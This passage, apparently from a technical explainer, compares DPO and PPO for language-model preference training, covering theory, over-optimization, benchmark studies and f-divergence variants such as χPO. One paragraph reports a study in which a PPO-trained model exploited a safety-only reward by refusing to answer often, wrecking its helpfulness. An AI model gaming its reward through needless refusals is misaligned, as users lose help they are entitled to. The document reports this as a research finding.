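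This advantage depends on fitting the reward model by searching for the best small set of features, which is impractical when d is large. A practical version has a weaker guarantee of √((k log d)/n). The lower limit on DPO's error applies only when n is at least about d², which is a million comparisons in this example. At that size, the practical guarantee is 0.008, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The theory therefore shows that a reward model can learn from less data, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward-model training achieves this.

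Their experiments provide some evidence that it does. They trained the same GPT-2 model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, once as a reward model and once with DPO. As the dataset shrank, the reward model learned preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did.

### Over-optimization in both methods

PPO also depends on how well its reward model generalises, and that model learns from the same limited comparisons as DPO. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and trace both methods' errors to the data's narrow coverage. The KL penalty partly protects PPO, to a degree that depends on the size of the reward model's error and on how unlikely the response was under the reference model.

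Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates one of them. The table shows the probability PPO's target policy assigns to that response at β = 0.1.

| Reference probability | Overrated by 0.5 | Overrated by 1 | Overrated by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a trillion | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.05% |

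PPO's KL penalty works well against reward model errors on responses that the reference model would almost never write, unless the error is very large. It offers little protection when the response is only somewhat unlikely, and PPO can find these errors quickly because it samples many responses and reinforces the ones with high scores. The DPO loss has no comparable limit for a response outside the dataset, because the loss can be the same whether the model gives that response a high or low probability. But DPO doesn't search for responses that a reward model overrates. Probability can instead move to responses that no reward model would score highly, such as the repeated word in the earlier example.

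Xu and colleagues experimented with a dataset that labels responses for both helpfulness and safety. They removed every pair in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe, so the reward model learned only about safety. The PPO model exploited this gap in the data by often refusing to answer, since refusing is always safe. Its helpfulness score was −8.0, compared with 5.9 when they removed only the pairs with two unsafe responses. DPO's score fell less, from 2.5 to −2.9.

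Narrower data also weakened both methods when Xu and colleagues trained on only part of a dialogue dataset. As scored by a separate reward model, PPO lost about 60% of its improvement over the SFT model and DPO lost about 85%, and PPO still scored higher.

Over-optimization is easier to notice in PPO, because each batch contains newly generated responses whose scores and KL divergence developers can track. They can also check the scores against a second reward model, as Bai and colleagues did. In DPO, the loss can keep falling while the model's outputs get worse. Developers can track the log-probability of chosen responses with little extra computation, but a drop may be harmless or even desirable, so they still have to generate responses and check them.

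## What direct comparisons of DPO and PPO found

Rafailov and colleagues found in 2023 that DPO performed better than PPO, but Xu and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. Much of the disagreement comes from how well each team tuned PPO. The two methods also use different data, since PPO learns from responses the model generates during training, while ordinary DPO learns from a fixed dataset. Later experiments train DPO on newly generated responses too, which helps separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

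### The first comparisons, in 2023

Rafailov and colleagues first compared DPO and PPO on a task where they knew the true reward. GPT-2 Large continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier both labelled the preference pairs and scored the results. The researchers recorded each model's average reward and its reverse KL from the reference model over 22 training runs with different methods and settings. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every KL, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model.

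That last result suggests that PPO did not fully optimise its objective. If a policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty, no other policy that the same network can represent has both a higher reward and a lower KL. DPO therefore could not have beaten PPO on both measures if PPO had fully optimised the classifier's scores minus the penalty. In this experiment, which used a small model and an easy task, DPO came closer to the optimum that the two methods share.

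Rafailov and colleagues then trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with human-written ones. DPO, whose β they had barely tuned, won about 61% of comparisons, and PPO won about 57%. Both figures are for a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most probable token. PPO did best at this temperature. At higher temperatures, its win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J model, while DPO's fell much less.

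Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. With 272 responses, the standard error is about 3 points, so this is a fairly clear lead. GPT-4's choices between the same summaries depended on the prompt. When instructed to judge only which summary covered the important information better, GPT-4 chose DPO's 47% of the time. When instructed to consider conciseness as well, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because it brought GPT-4's choices closer to those of people, who favored long, repetitive summaries less often than GPT-4 did.

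The same models also summarised news articles without further training. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%. PPO also used extra unlabelled Reddit prompts, which DPO cannot use, but these did not help it generalise better to news.

The dialogue experiment provides little evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues used a PPO model that someone else had trained and released, and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. As a stand-in for PPO, they sampled 128 responses per prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well as this or better.

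### Xu and colleagues' tuned PPO

PPO had been used to train ChatGPT and Claude, yet DPO models led the academic benchmarks. Xu and colleagues suspected that academic PPO runs were poorly set up, and tested three changes. They rescaled the advantages in each batch, used larger batches to average out more of the noise, and replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the trained model's weights, so that the penalty restrained the model less as training went on.

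The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another. The dialogue model is Llama-2-7B, and a separate reward model scores its responses. The programming model is Code Llama 34B, tested on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty. A problem counts as solved if any of five programs the model writes passes its tests.

| Training | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition |
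|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory programming problems as the model it started from. Iterative DPO solved 34.2% of them, more than basic PPO but fewer than tuned PPO. On dialogue, tuning PPO made little difference, and basic PPO already scored above DPO's 0.611.

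The best PPO runs also did not optimise the standard objective, which keeps the reference model fixed, because they used a moving-average reference. But PPO was already well ahead on programming before this change.

GPT-4 also compared the dialogue models' responses directly. It preferred PPO in 42% of cases and DPO in 30%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, PPO won 58% of comparisons, the same share that human judges had given DPO in the summarisation experiment. The gap was smaller when GPT-4 compared each model's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. PPO won 57% of those comparisons and DPO won 55%.

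### Both methods on the same data

In 2024, the Tülu 2.5 project trained 13-billion-parameter models with DPO and with PPO on the same preference datasets. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 higher in coding and 2.3 higher in safety, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. These differences are much smaller than those Xu and colleagues found on programming.

Lambert worked on the project and described it in *RLHF roundup*, an issue of the AI newsletter Interconnects. Switching to PPO on the same data raised the overall score by 1.2 points. The team then tried a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which raised some benchmark scores but not others, and extra reasoning prompts, which did not reliably help. Lambert says the PPO models were still very wordy, although they scored well on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge,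 and Lambert takes this mismatch as a warning against trusting its scores blindly.

### Why the winners differ

The quality of the PPO run matters most where the tasks are similar. On Reddit summaries, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO ahead of PPO by 4 points. Ji and colleagues, who also used GPT-4 as the judge, found PPO ahead by 21 points when they compared each method's summaries with the dataset's chosen ones. The two studies differ in their models and judging details, but nothing in the theory of the two methods predicts such a reversal. A failed DPO run can also distort results in PPO's favour. On CodeContests, a set of harder programming problems, Xu and colleagues' DPO model solved nothing and wrote many meaningless snippets of code. Its training run broke down, so the result is weak evidence of how well DPO could do with other settings or data.

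DPO depends more than PPO on where the preference pairs come from. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then trained it on SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and safety separately and whose responses differ from Alpaca's. The table gives the share of safe responses after training and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, a released model.

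| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.6 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.2 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.6 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.7 |
| PPO after the same fine-tuning | 99.6% | 4.5 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points, while PPO was almost perfectly safe without it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites several earlier studies that agree, finding DPO more sensitive than PPO to data quality and to a mismatch between the data and the model's original domain.

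PPO's lead also tends to be larger on programming than on conversation. A program's tests give an exact reward, so PPO has no reward model errors to exploit. The tests can also score any program the model writes during training, including programs with mistakes that no dataset contains.

When the gap between methods is small, how their outputs are judged can matter as much as the method. In the summarisation study, GPT-4's results differed by 7 points between its two prompts, more than the 4-point gap between DPO and PPO.

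### Giving DPO new responses

In ordinary comparisons, PPO differs from DPO in both its loss and its data. Iterative DPO removes part of the difference in data. The current model generates new responses, a reward model or a checker labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs before the process repeats. If the model generates new responses before every update, the method is called online DPO. Both versions lose much of DPO's simplicity because they need sampling and a source of labels, but they still don't need PPO's value network.

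*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found in an early test that an iterative form of DPO beat offline DPO, both in GPT-4's judgement and on a "gold" reward, a stand-in for the true reward. The iterative form also lost less reward on prompts unlike those in training.

The most informative experiment is by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied only how often the model that wrote the responses received the latest weights. In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses, so none came from another source, and the only difference from the online runs was that the responses grew out of date as training went on.

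One study compared DPO with GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value network. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For general instructions, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a pair. The table shows accuracy on Math500 and results on two instruction benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (win rate, judged by GPT-4) and Arena-Hard (score, judged by GPT-4o).

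| Training | New weights for the response writer | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

In this experiment, GRPO clearly outperforms offline DPO. When DPO is trained on newly generated responses, it matches GRPO on mathematics, beats it on AlpacaEval and trails it on Arena-Hard. Most of the gap between GRPO and offline DPO therefore comes from the training data, with little due to the loss.

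DPO could train on responses generated by a slightly older copy of the model. On mathematics, it scored 58.9 when that copy received new weights only every 100 updates, but on general instructions the same interval made training too unstable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs diverge suddenly, and reduced the problem by changing an optimizer setting. On mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed instead of updating it made very short responses and a drop in performance more likely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* likewise warns that relying too heavily on the model's own responses can make DPO unstable.

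Training on new responses also seems to limit likelihood displacement. On mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from adding a loss term that raises the probability of chosen responses. They attribute this to those probabilities not having fallen much without the term.

The experiment's main limits are that it used a single starting model and that its reward model favoured long answers, so responses to general instructions grew longer during training. The instruction benchmarks correct for length, but Lambert's experience with PPO models suggests the correction is incomplete.

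### Why new responses help

It is not obvious why online training should work better than offline DPO when its reward model learned from the same preference pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that passing data through a reward model can only lose information, and sampling from the current model cannot create any. They tested several explanations and found the most support for a generation-verification gap. For many tasks, judging a response is simpler than writing one, so a reward model is easier to learn from the preference pairs than a good policy. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

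This agrees with Shi and colleagues' earlier finding that a reward model can learn from fewer comparisons than DPO. It also fits the online DPO results, because online DPO uses the same reward model to label new responses. If this explanation is right, the advantage should shrink on tasks where judging a response is as hard as writing it.

Training on new responses can also change the policy DPO reaches, even with perfect optimisation. Shi and colleagues construct a policy with one parameter, which can range from −4 to 4. Offline DPO settles between 0 and 2, and PPO-style training does no better. Online DPO moves to 4, where the average reward is higher. The model cannot represent the target policy, so the result depends on the mix of comparisons, which online DPO changes as it trains.

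### Where new responses did not close the gap

Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO fixed the safety problem on SafeRLHF but not the loss of helpfulness. After four rounds, 99.9% of the model's responses were safe, slightly more than with PPO. The DPO model's helpfulness score was still −3.0, compared with 4.5 for the PPO model, which started from the same fine-tuned model.

On dialogue, iterative DPO came closer to PPO than standard DPO did, but still trailed it. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 36% of cases and iterative DPO's in 28%, with ties in the other 36%. On introductory APPS programming problems, iterative DPO made the starting model worse at every model size.

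| Code Llama model | SFT only | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

PPO did not help the smallest model, but its advantage grew with model size. On CodeContests, the 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted ten, chosen using the public tests. With PPO, it solved 22.4% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% for the SFT model, 3.2% for iterative DPO and 0% for ordinary DPO. The best previous result, from DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode, was 16.4%.

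A noisy reward cannot explain these failures, because tests decided which programs were correct. But the base model wrote five programs for each APPS problem, and when none of them worked, Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the chosen response. So on the hardest problems, even iterative DPO learned from programs that the model was unlikely to write. Lanchantin and colleagues instead skipped problems for which the model produced no correct response.

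The pairs may also be unsuitable for DPO. A correct and an incorrect program for the same problem can share most of their text, and Fisch and colleagues found that pairs of similar responses degrade fastest. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their results show that collecting new responses in rounds is not always enough, but they do not show that the DPO loss would fail on code if the responses were always current. On mathematics, where a checker also gave an exact reward, online DPO did as well as GRPO.

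### Controlled comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The largest comparison, *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google Research and KAIST, 2025), gave every method the same tuning budget. It included more than 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and varied three settings for each method, usually with three values for each. DPO ran online. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared the trained models' responses with those of the SFT model on 200 prompts.

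| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| EXO | 51% | 48% |

Online DPO led PPO by 10 or 11 points, a little more than twice the standard error of the difference. The judge was right only about 70% of the time, which adds uncertainty. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method that PPO builds on, did as well as online DPO, and so did GRPO, so PPO's weakness in this experiment comes from its particular form or settings rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

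The settings are a plausible cause, because the researchers varied PPO's learning rate, KL penalty strength and sampling temperature but not its batch size, which made a large difference in Xu and colleagues' programming runs. EXO, which minimizes the reverse KL to the target, beat DPO in Ji and colleagues' experiments, but its low scores here are evidence that minimizing the reverse KL is not enough to beat DPO.

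*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods using the same code, training data and optimizer, with Qwen 2.5 models trained on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. With 1.5 billion parameters, an online variant of GRPO scored 58.0% and offline DPO scored 49.1%. With 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher than the GRPO variant, 34.0% to 32.5%. Li did no online runs on models with more than 1.5 billion parameters and did not report results for PPO itself.

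The 9-point lead probably reflects something narrower than mathematical ability. On MATH, a harder test, the 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. GSM8K scores also depended heavily on the format of the answer. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% when the scoring program searched the text for an answer, but only 10.7% when the program required the exact format. Two other online variants scored far below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, at 39.6% and 5.2%. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so they did not share DPO's objective.

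Li also compared 19 alternatives to the DPO loss, including EXO, IPO and Cal-DPO, with five runs each. None was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. Because Li corrected for making 19 comparisons, the test could miss moderate gains. ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but the difference was not significant. Even so, the choice of loss usually mattered less than the 9-point gap between the best online method and offline DPO.

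In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (June 2026), Sinha, Garg and colleagues found almost no difference in quality between DPO and PPO. They trained three small models on UltraFeedback and had GPT-5.4-mini grade the models' answers on MT-Bench, a test with open-ended questions in eight categories.

| Model | Before training | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 |
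| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.37 |

Neither method changed any model's score by more than 0.14 points. All three models had already gone through instruction training, and Sinha and colleagues updated only small added matrices (a technique called LoRA), so the training may have been too light to reveal a difference between the methods. The two methods did affect the models' internal states differently. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using those states. DPO made this harder in Llama and Qwen, while PPO left it about the same.

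### How developers combine the methods

Current practice has moved away from choosing between offline DPO and classic PPO. Spangher and colleagues write that PPO has fallen out of favour, and Lanchantin and colleagues describe DPO and GRPO as the standard methods. Lambert still counts PPO among the core algorithms, along with REINFORCE and GRPO, and describes GRPO as especially popular for reasoning models. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1 on both open-ended tasks and problems with checkable answers.

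Some developers use DPO and reinforcement learning one after the other. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 with SFT, then DPO, and then PPO on problems whose answers a program can check. It trained its Olmo 3 models in the same order but used a method based on GRPO for the last stage. DPO can learn from preference data on open-ended requests with little compute, and the later stage can use an exact reward.

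Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments give some support for this order, although they used online DPO for both stages. A model trained on general instructions first and mathematics second scored 54.7% on Math500. A model trained in the opposite order scored 33.3%, below the 47.4% it had before any of this training. The order made little difference to the Arena-Hard scores, which were 62.3 and 61.2. Training on both kinds of task at once gave the highest Math500 score of the three, 57.3%, but a lower Arena-Hard score of 57.1.

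Online DPO has the advantage of needing less memory than GRPO, because it trains on two responses per prompt instead of a larger group. Semi-online DPO has a further advantage for large models, because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for new weights after every update.

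## Replacing the reverse KL penalty with another divergence

Replacing the reverse KL penalty with another divergence changes the target policy π* itself. Wang and colleagues showed how to train directly on preference pairs under several other penalties, using a family of losses called f-DPO. The objective becomes

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · D_f(π, π_ref),

where D_f is the f-divergence for a chosen function f of the probability ratio u = π/π_ref.

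### How f-DPO removes the normaliser

DPO works because the intractable sum Z(x) enters the reward as a separate term, which cancels when Bradley-Terry compares two responses. Wang and colleagues begin with a formula for other penalties that copies the shape of the DPO result:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · g(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where g is the inverse of f′.

Solving for the reward gives r = β · f′(Z · u). For reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant, so log(Z · u) splits into log Z + log u and Z cancels. For forward KL, f′(Z · u) is −1/(Z · u), so Z remains as a factor and must be estimated.

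This formula is also generally wrong for divergences other than reverse KL. For forward KL, for example, g(r/β) is −β/r. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 2, the formula multiplies the better response's reference probability by a factor half as large as the worse one's.

The conditions for a constrained maximum give the correct answer. The probabilities must add up to 1, and none can be negative. The requirement on the sum introduces a multiplier λ, and the requirement on each response introduces a multiplier α(y), which is never negative. At the maximum, every response satisfies

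r(x, y) − β · f′(u) − λ + α(y) = 0.

The multiplier α(y) can differ from zero only where the policy gives the response zero probability. That never happens if f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. Moving a tiny amount of probability to a missing response would then reduce the penalty by more than any finite reward gap could cost. Every α(y) is therefore zero, and

r(x, y) = β · f′(u) + λ.

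Since λ depends only on the prompt, it cancels from any comparison of two responses. The loss is

L = −E[log σ(β · f′(u_c) − β · f′(u_r))],

where u_c and u_r are the probability ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The implicit reward is now β · f′(u), and computing it takes the same four log-probabilities per pair as DPO.

Wang and colleagues' theorem excludes total variation and the chi-squared divergence. For total variation, the derivative f′ takes only the values ½ and −½, so it shows whether a response has become more likely but not by how much. For chi-squared, f′(0) is finite, so the optimal policy can give some responses zero probability.

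### What each penalty does during training

The slope of f′ determines how much the implicit reward changes when a response's probability changes. The table shows this as the increase in implicit reward per unit increase in log u. The JSD row uses Wang and colleagues' scale, which is twice the usual one.

| Divergence | f(u) | f′(u) | Rise per unit of log u | At u = 0.1 | At u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
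| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | β | β | β |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | β/u | 10β | 0.1β |
| JSD | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | β/(1 + u) | 0.91β | 0.09β |

The α-divergences have a slope of β/u^α, which fills the range between the two KL directions as α goes from 0 to 1.

Under forward KL and JSD, the implicit reward increases little when a response that training has already made much more likely becomes even more likely. The reward can never rise more than β above its starting value under forward KL, or more than β log 2 under JSD. A larger margin requires lowering the probability of the rejected response.

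With forward KL, lowering the rejected response's probability quickly produces a large margin. If β = 0.1 and the chosen response keeps its reference probability, the pair's weight in the gradient drops to 0.1 once the rejected response is 23 times less likely than under the reference model. At the same β, the forward KL loss therefore stops changing the model much earlier than the DPO loss.

If both log-ratios fall by the same amount, the margin stays the same under DPO's reverse KL. Under forward KL, it grows as long as the rejected response has the lower ratio, so lowering the probability of both responses by the same factor reduces the loss. At β = 0.1, for example, the forward KL margin is 2.0 when the chosen and rejected log-ratios are +2 and −3, but about 325,000 when they are −10 and −15. The margin gained by raising the chosen response also grows as that response becomes less likely,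 but this does not by itself protect against likelihood displacement, because the margin gained by lowering the rejected response grows even faster. JSD behaves almost like reverse KL once both ratios are far below 1.

### The optimal policies compared

A prompt with three possible responses shows how the target changes. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the response with the highest reward is the least likely. For each penalty, we solve r = β · f′(u) + λ for u and adjust λ until the probabilities add up to 1. With forward KL, for example, u = β/(λ − r), and at β = 1, λ is about 2.21.

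| Penalty | β | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Reverse KL | 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| Forward KL | 1 | 27% | 25% | 48% |
| JSD | 1 | 8% | 14% | 77% |
| JSD | 2 | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | under 0.001% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 3% | 3% | 94% |
| JSD | 0.2 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At β = 1, a JSD penalty lets the policy move much further from the reference model than either KL penalty does, mostly because JSD is scaled smaller. For small changes, every smooth f-divergence is close to ½ · f″(1) times the average of (u − 1)², so f″(1) measures the penalty's strength near the reference model. f″(1) is 1 for both KL directions and ½ for JSD as Wang and colleagues scale it. JSD therefore needs twice the β to match the KL penalties there, or four times with the usual definition of JSD.

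Forward and reverse KL penalties that are matched in strength near the reference model still differ further from it. At β = 1, forward KL gives the best response a probability of 48%, while reverse KL gives it 34%. Forward KL also lowers the probability of the middle response below its reference value, while reverse KL raises it. Forward KL is therefore not always the more cautious penalty.

At β = 0.1, reverse KL leaves almost no probability on the two weaker responses, whereas forward KL leaves about 3% on each. When β is small, forward KL gives a weaker response a probability of roughly β · π_ref divided by its reward gap from the best response, so halving β roughly halves that probability. Under reverse KL, the probability falls exponentially as β shrinks.

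The same β can therefore give each penalty a different strength, and the right conversion between β values depends on how far the policy moves. Wang and colleagues set β to 0.1 for every divergence in their f-DPO experiment on film reviews, so some of the differences they found in reward and diversity may come from the penalty's strength rather than its shape.

### PPO with other penalties

PPO can in principle optimise the same objectives. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used it to train GPT-2 Large on the film-review task. They first put the penalty in the reward, as standard PPO does, but training became unstable with forward KL and JSD.

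They attribute this to the size of the penalties. The forward KL is the mean of (1/u) · log(1/u) over the trained model's samples. This term becomes very large when the model generates a sample that is now much less likely under it than under the reference model. When the sample is 100 times less likely (u = 0.01), the forward KL term is 461, the JSD term is 64 and the reverse KL term is only −4.6. Rare penalties of several hundred times β are very difficult for PPO's value network to predict.

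The update direction is probably also part of the problem. Putting the penalty in the reward leaves out part of the gradient. That part averages to zero for the plain log-ratio, as *A Comedy of Estimators* shows, but not for the forward KL and JSD terms.

The reward that follows the true gradient is −β · f′(u), from the formula Go and colleagues derived for distances to a target. The next table compares the two adjustments for a sample with u = 0.01, each shifted so that it is zero at u = 1.

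| Penalty | Adjustment to the reward in Wang and colleagues' version | Adjustment that follows the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | +4.6β | +4.6β |
| JSD | −64β | +3.9β |
| Forward KL | −461β | +99β |

If a sample has u = 0.01, the model has made it a hundred times less likely, so a penalty for leaving the reference model should raise its probability. The sampled forward KL and JSD terms instead lower it further. A better value network would not fix this, because the average update moves the model away from the reference model.

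Wang and colleagues then moved the penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss, which they minimised by ordinary gradient descent. For JSD, forward KL and the α-divergences, this change gave PPO a higher reward at the same divergence. f-DPO did better than both versions of PPO, even though they trained on the true reward. The comparison shows that f-DPO is easier to optimise with these penalties, but PPO with −β · f′(u) in the reward would have been a stronger baseline.

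A sampled penalty in the loss can also be incorrect. For use in the loss, Zhang and Ba give a forward KL estimator whose value and gradient are both correct on average. The estimator is w · log w, where w = 1/u and the training program treats the w outside the logarithm as a constant. They reduce the noise by adding a term whose value is always zero and whose gradient averages to zero. They also compute the divergence exactly for the k most likely tokens under the reference model and use a sample only for the rest.

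### Rare responses and the chi-squared penalty

The optima above suggest that forward KL and JSD may be bad at stopping the model from exploiting errors in the reward, since both gave the unlikely response more probability than reverse KL did. In the earlier example, all responses are equally good but the reward model overrates one of them, here by 1. The table gives that response's probability under the optimal policy, with β chosen so that all the penalties are equally strong near the reference model. The last row uses the sum of reverse KL and the chi-squared divergence.

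| Penalty | β | Reference probability 1 in 100 | Reference probability 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| JSD | 0.2 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Chi-squared plus reverse KL | 0.05 | 18% | 0.002% |

With a forward KL penalty, the policy gives the overrated response 90% probability no matter how rare that response was under the reference model. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, nearly all of which become ten times less likely, so the penalty is about log 10, or 2.3 nats, almost regardless of which response gains the probability. JSD has the same weakness because it has a maximum value, so a large enough reward outweighs it. The reverse KL penalty does increase with the rarity of the response that gains probability, but only logarithmically.

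*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) argues that even this is too weak and proposes the chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = ½(u − 1)². A reward model is trained on the reference model's responses, so its average error on them is small. If training the language model shifts probability to other responses, the average error can grow by a factor of up to √C, where C is the average of u over the trained model's responses. C equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, so penalising that divergence directly limits how much the error can grow. KL has no such relation to the error. Moving 90% of the probability to a one-in-a-million response gives a reverse KL of 12 nats, but C is about 810,000 and the error could be 900 times as large.

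Chi-squared alone cannot replace the penalty in f-DPO because its optimum can contain zeros. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, the weaker one disappears completely once the reward gap reaches 2β. Huang and colleagues therefore add the reverse KL, which prevents zeros. The derivative of the combined function is u + log u, and the implicit reward of their method, χPO, is

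β · (u + log u).

χPO's code differs from DPO's in essentially one line. The weight on the KL term can be anything above 0 and up to 1 without affecting χPO's guarantee. χPO also clips the margin to between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible reward. Once a correctly ranked pair passes this limit, it has no further effect on training, so unanimous labels no longer push the margin towards infinity.

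The term u makes the implicit reward rise steeply for responses that training has made more likely. Under the optimal policy, u can therefore be at most about 1 + R/β, compared with up to exp(R/β) under reverse KL. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000. For responses that are now much less likely than under the reference model, u is close to zero, so the implicit reward is almost the same as DPO's.

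Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for χPO that requires less data coverage than DPO's. With n comparisons, χPO's average reward falls short of any competing policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is now the competing policy's average of u. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy. DPO's guarantee depends on the largest C of any policy that training might produce, which can be very large. The χPO proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a model that can represent the χPO optimum. The constant in the bound also grows with e^(2R), which is about 3,000 for rewards between 0 and 4. The best β depends on the competing policy's C, which nobody knows in advance.

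An example with four responses and n = 1,000 comparisons illustrates the difference. The reference model produces a safe response half the time, two rare responses with probability 1 in 2,000 each, and a bad response otherwise. The reward is 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for one of the rare responses, and 0 for the other rare response and the bad one. In about one dataset in seven, neither rare response appears, so it is impossible to tell from the data which of them is good.

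If DPO picks the wrong one, then with β = 0.05 it gives that worthless response 96% of the probability and the safe response 4%. The average reward falls to 0.02, below the reference model's 0.25. χPO with β = 0.025, whose penalty is equally strong near the reference model, gives the worthless response 1% and the safe one 99%.

The example also reproduces likelihood displacement. DPO lowers the probability of every response in the dataset, including the safe one that won its comparisons, because the model extrapolates a higher reward to a response outside the dataset. χPO raises the safe response's probability. With a larger β of 0.145, DPO gives the safe response a probability of 94%, so Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case in which DPO fails at every β.

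### The exact condition for a DPO-style loss

Wang and colleagues' theorem gives a sufficient condition on f. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) found a necessary and sufficient one in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. If f is smooth for u > 0 and its derivative has a limit at zero, the f-DPO loss follows from the penalised objective if and only if f′(u) falls to minus infinity as u approaches zero. If the derivative has no limit there, a slightly more general condition on the slope of f near zero applies instead.

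The function f does not have to be convex, because the derivation only requires that every response keep some probability at the optimum. The squared log-ratio f(u) = ½(log u)² is not convex but meets this condition. Multiplying it by u, which means averaging over the trained model's responses instead of the reference model's, breaks the condition because the derivative then rises to plus infinity as u approaches zero.

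Huang and colleagues prove that if f is convex, a policy maximises the penalised objective under its own implicit reward. If f is not convex, f′ can take the same value at two different ratios, and a policy that minimises the loss may not maximise the objective.

### A test for likelihood displacement

Pipano and colleagues also use f to explain likelihood displacement. They consider an altered objective in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Their first lemma shows that this objective leads to exactly the same f-DPO loss as the original, so the loss does not determine whether the penalty also restrains the model on responses outside the dataset.

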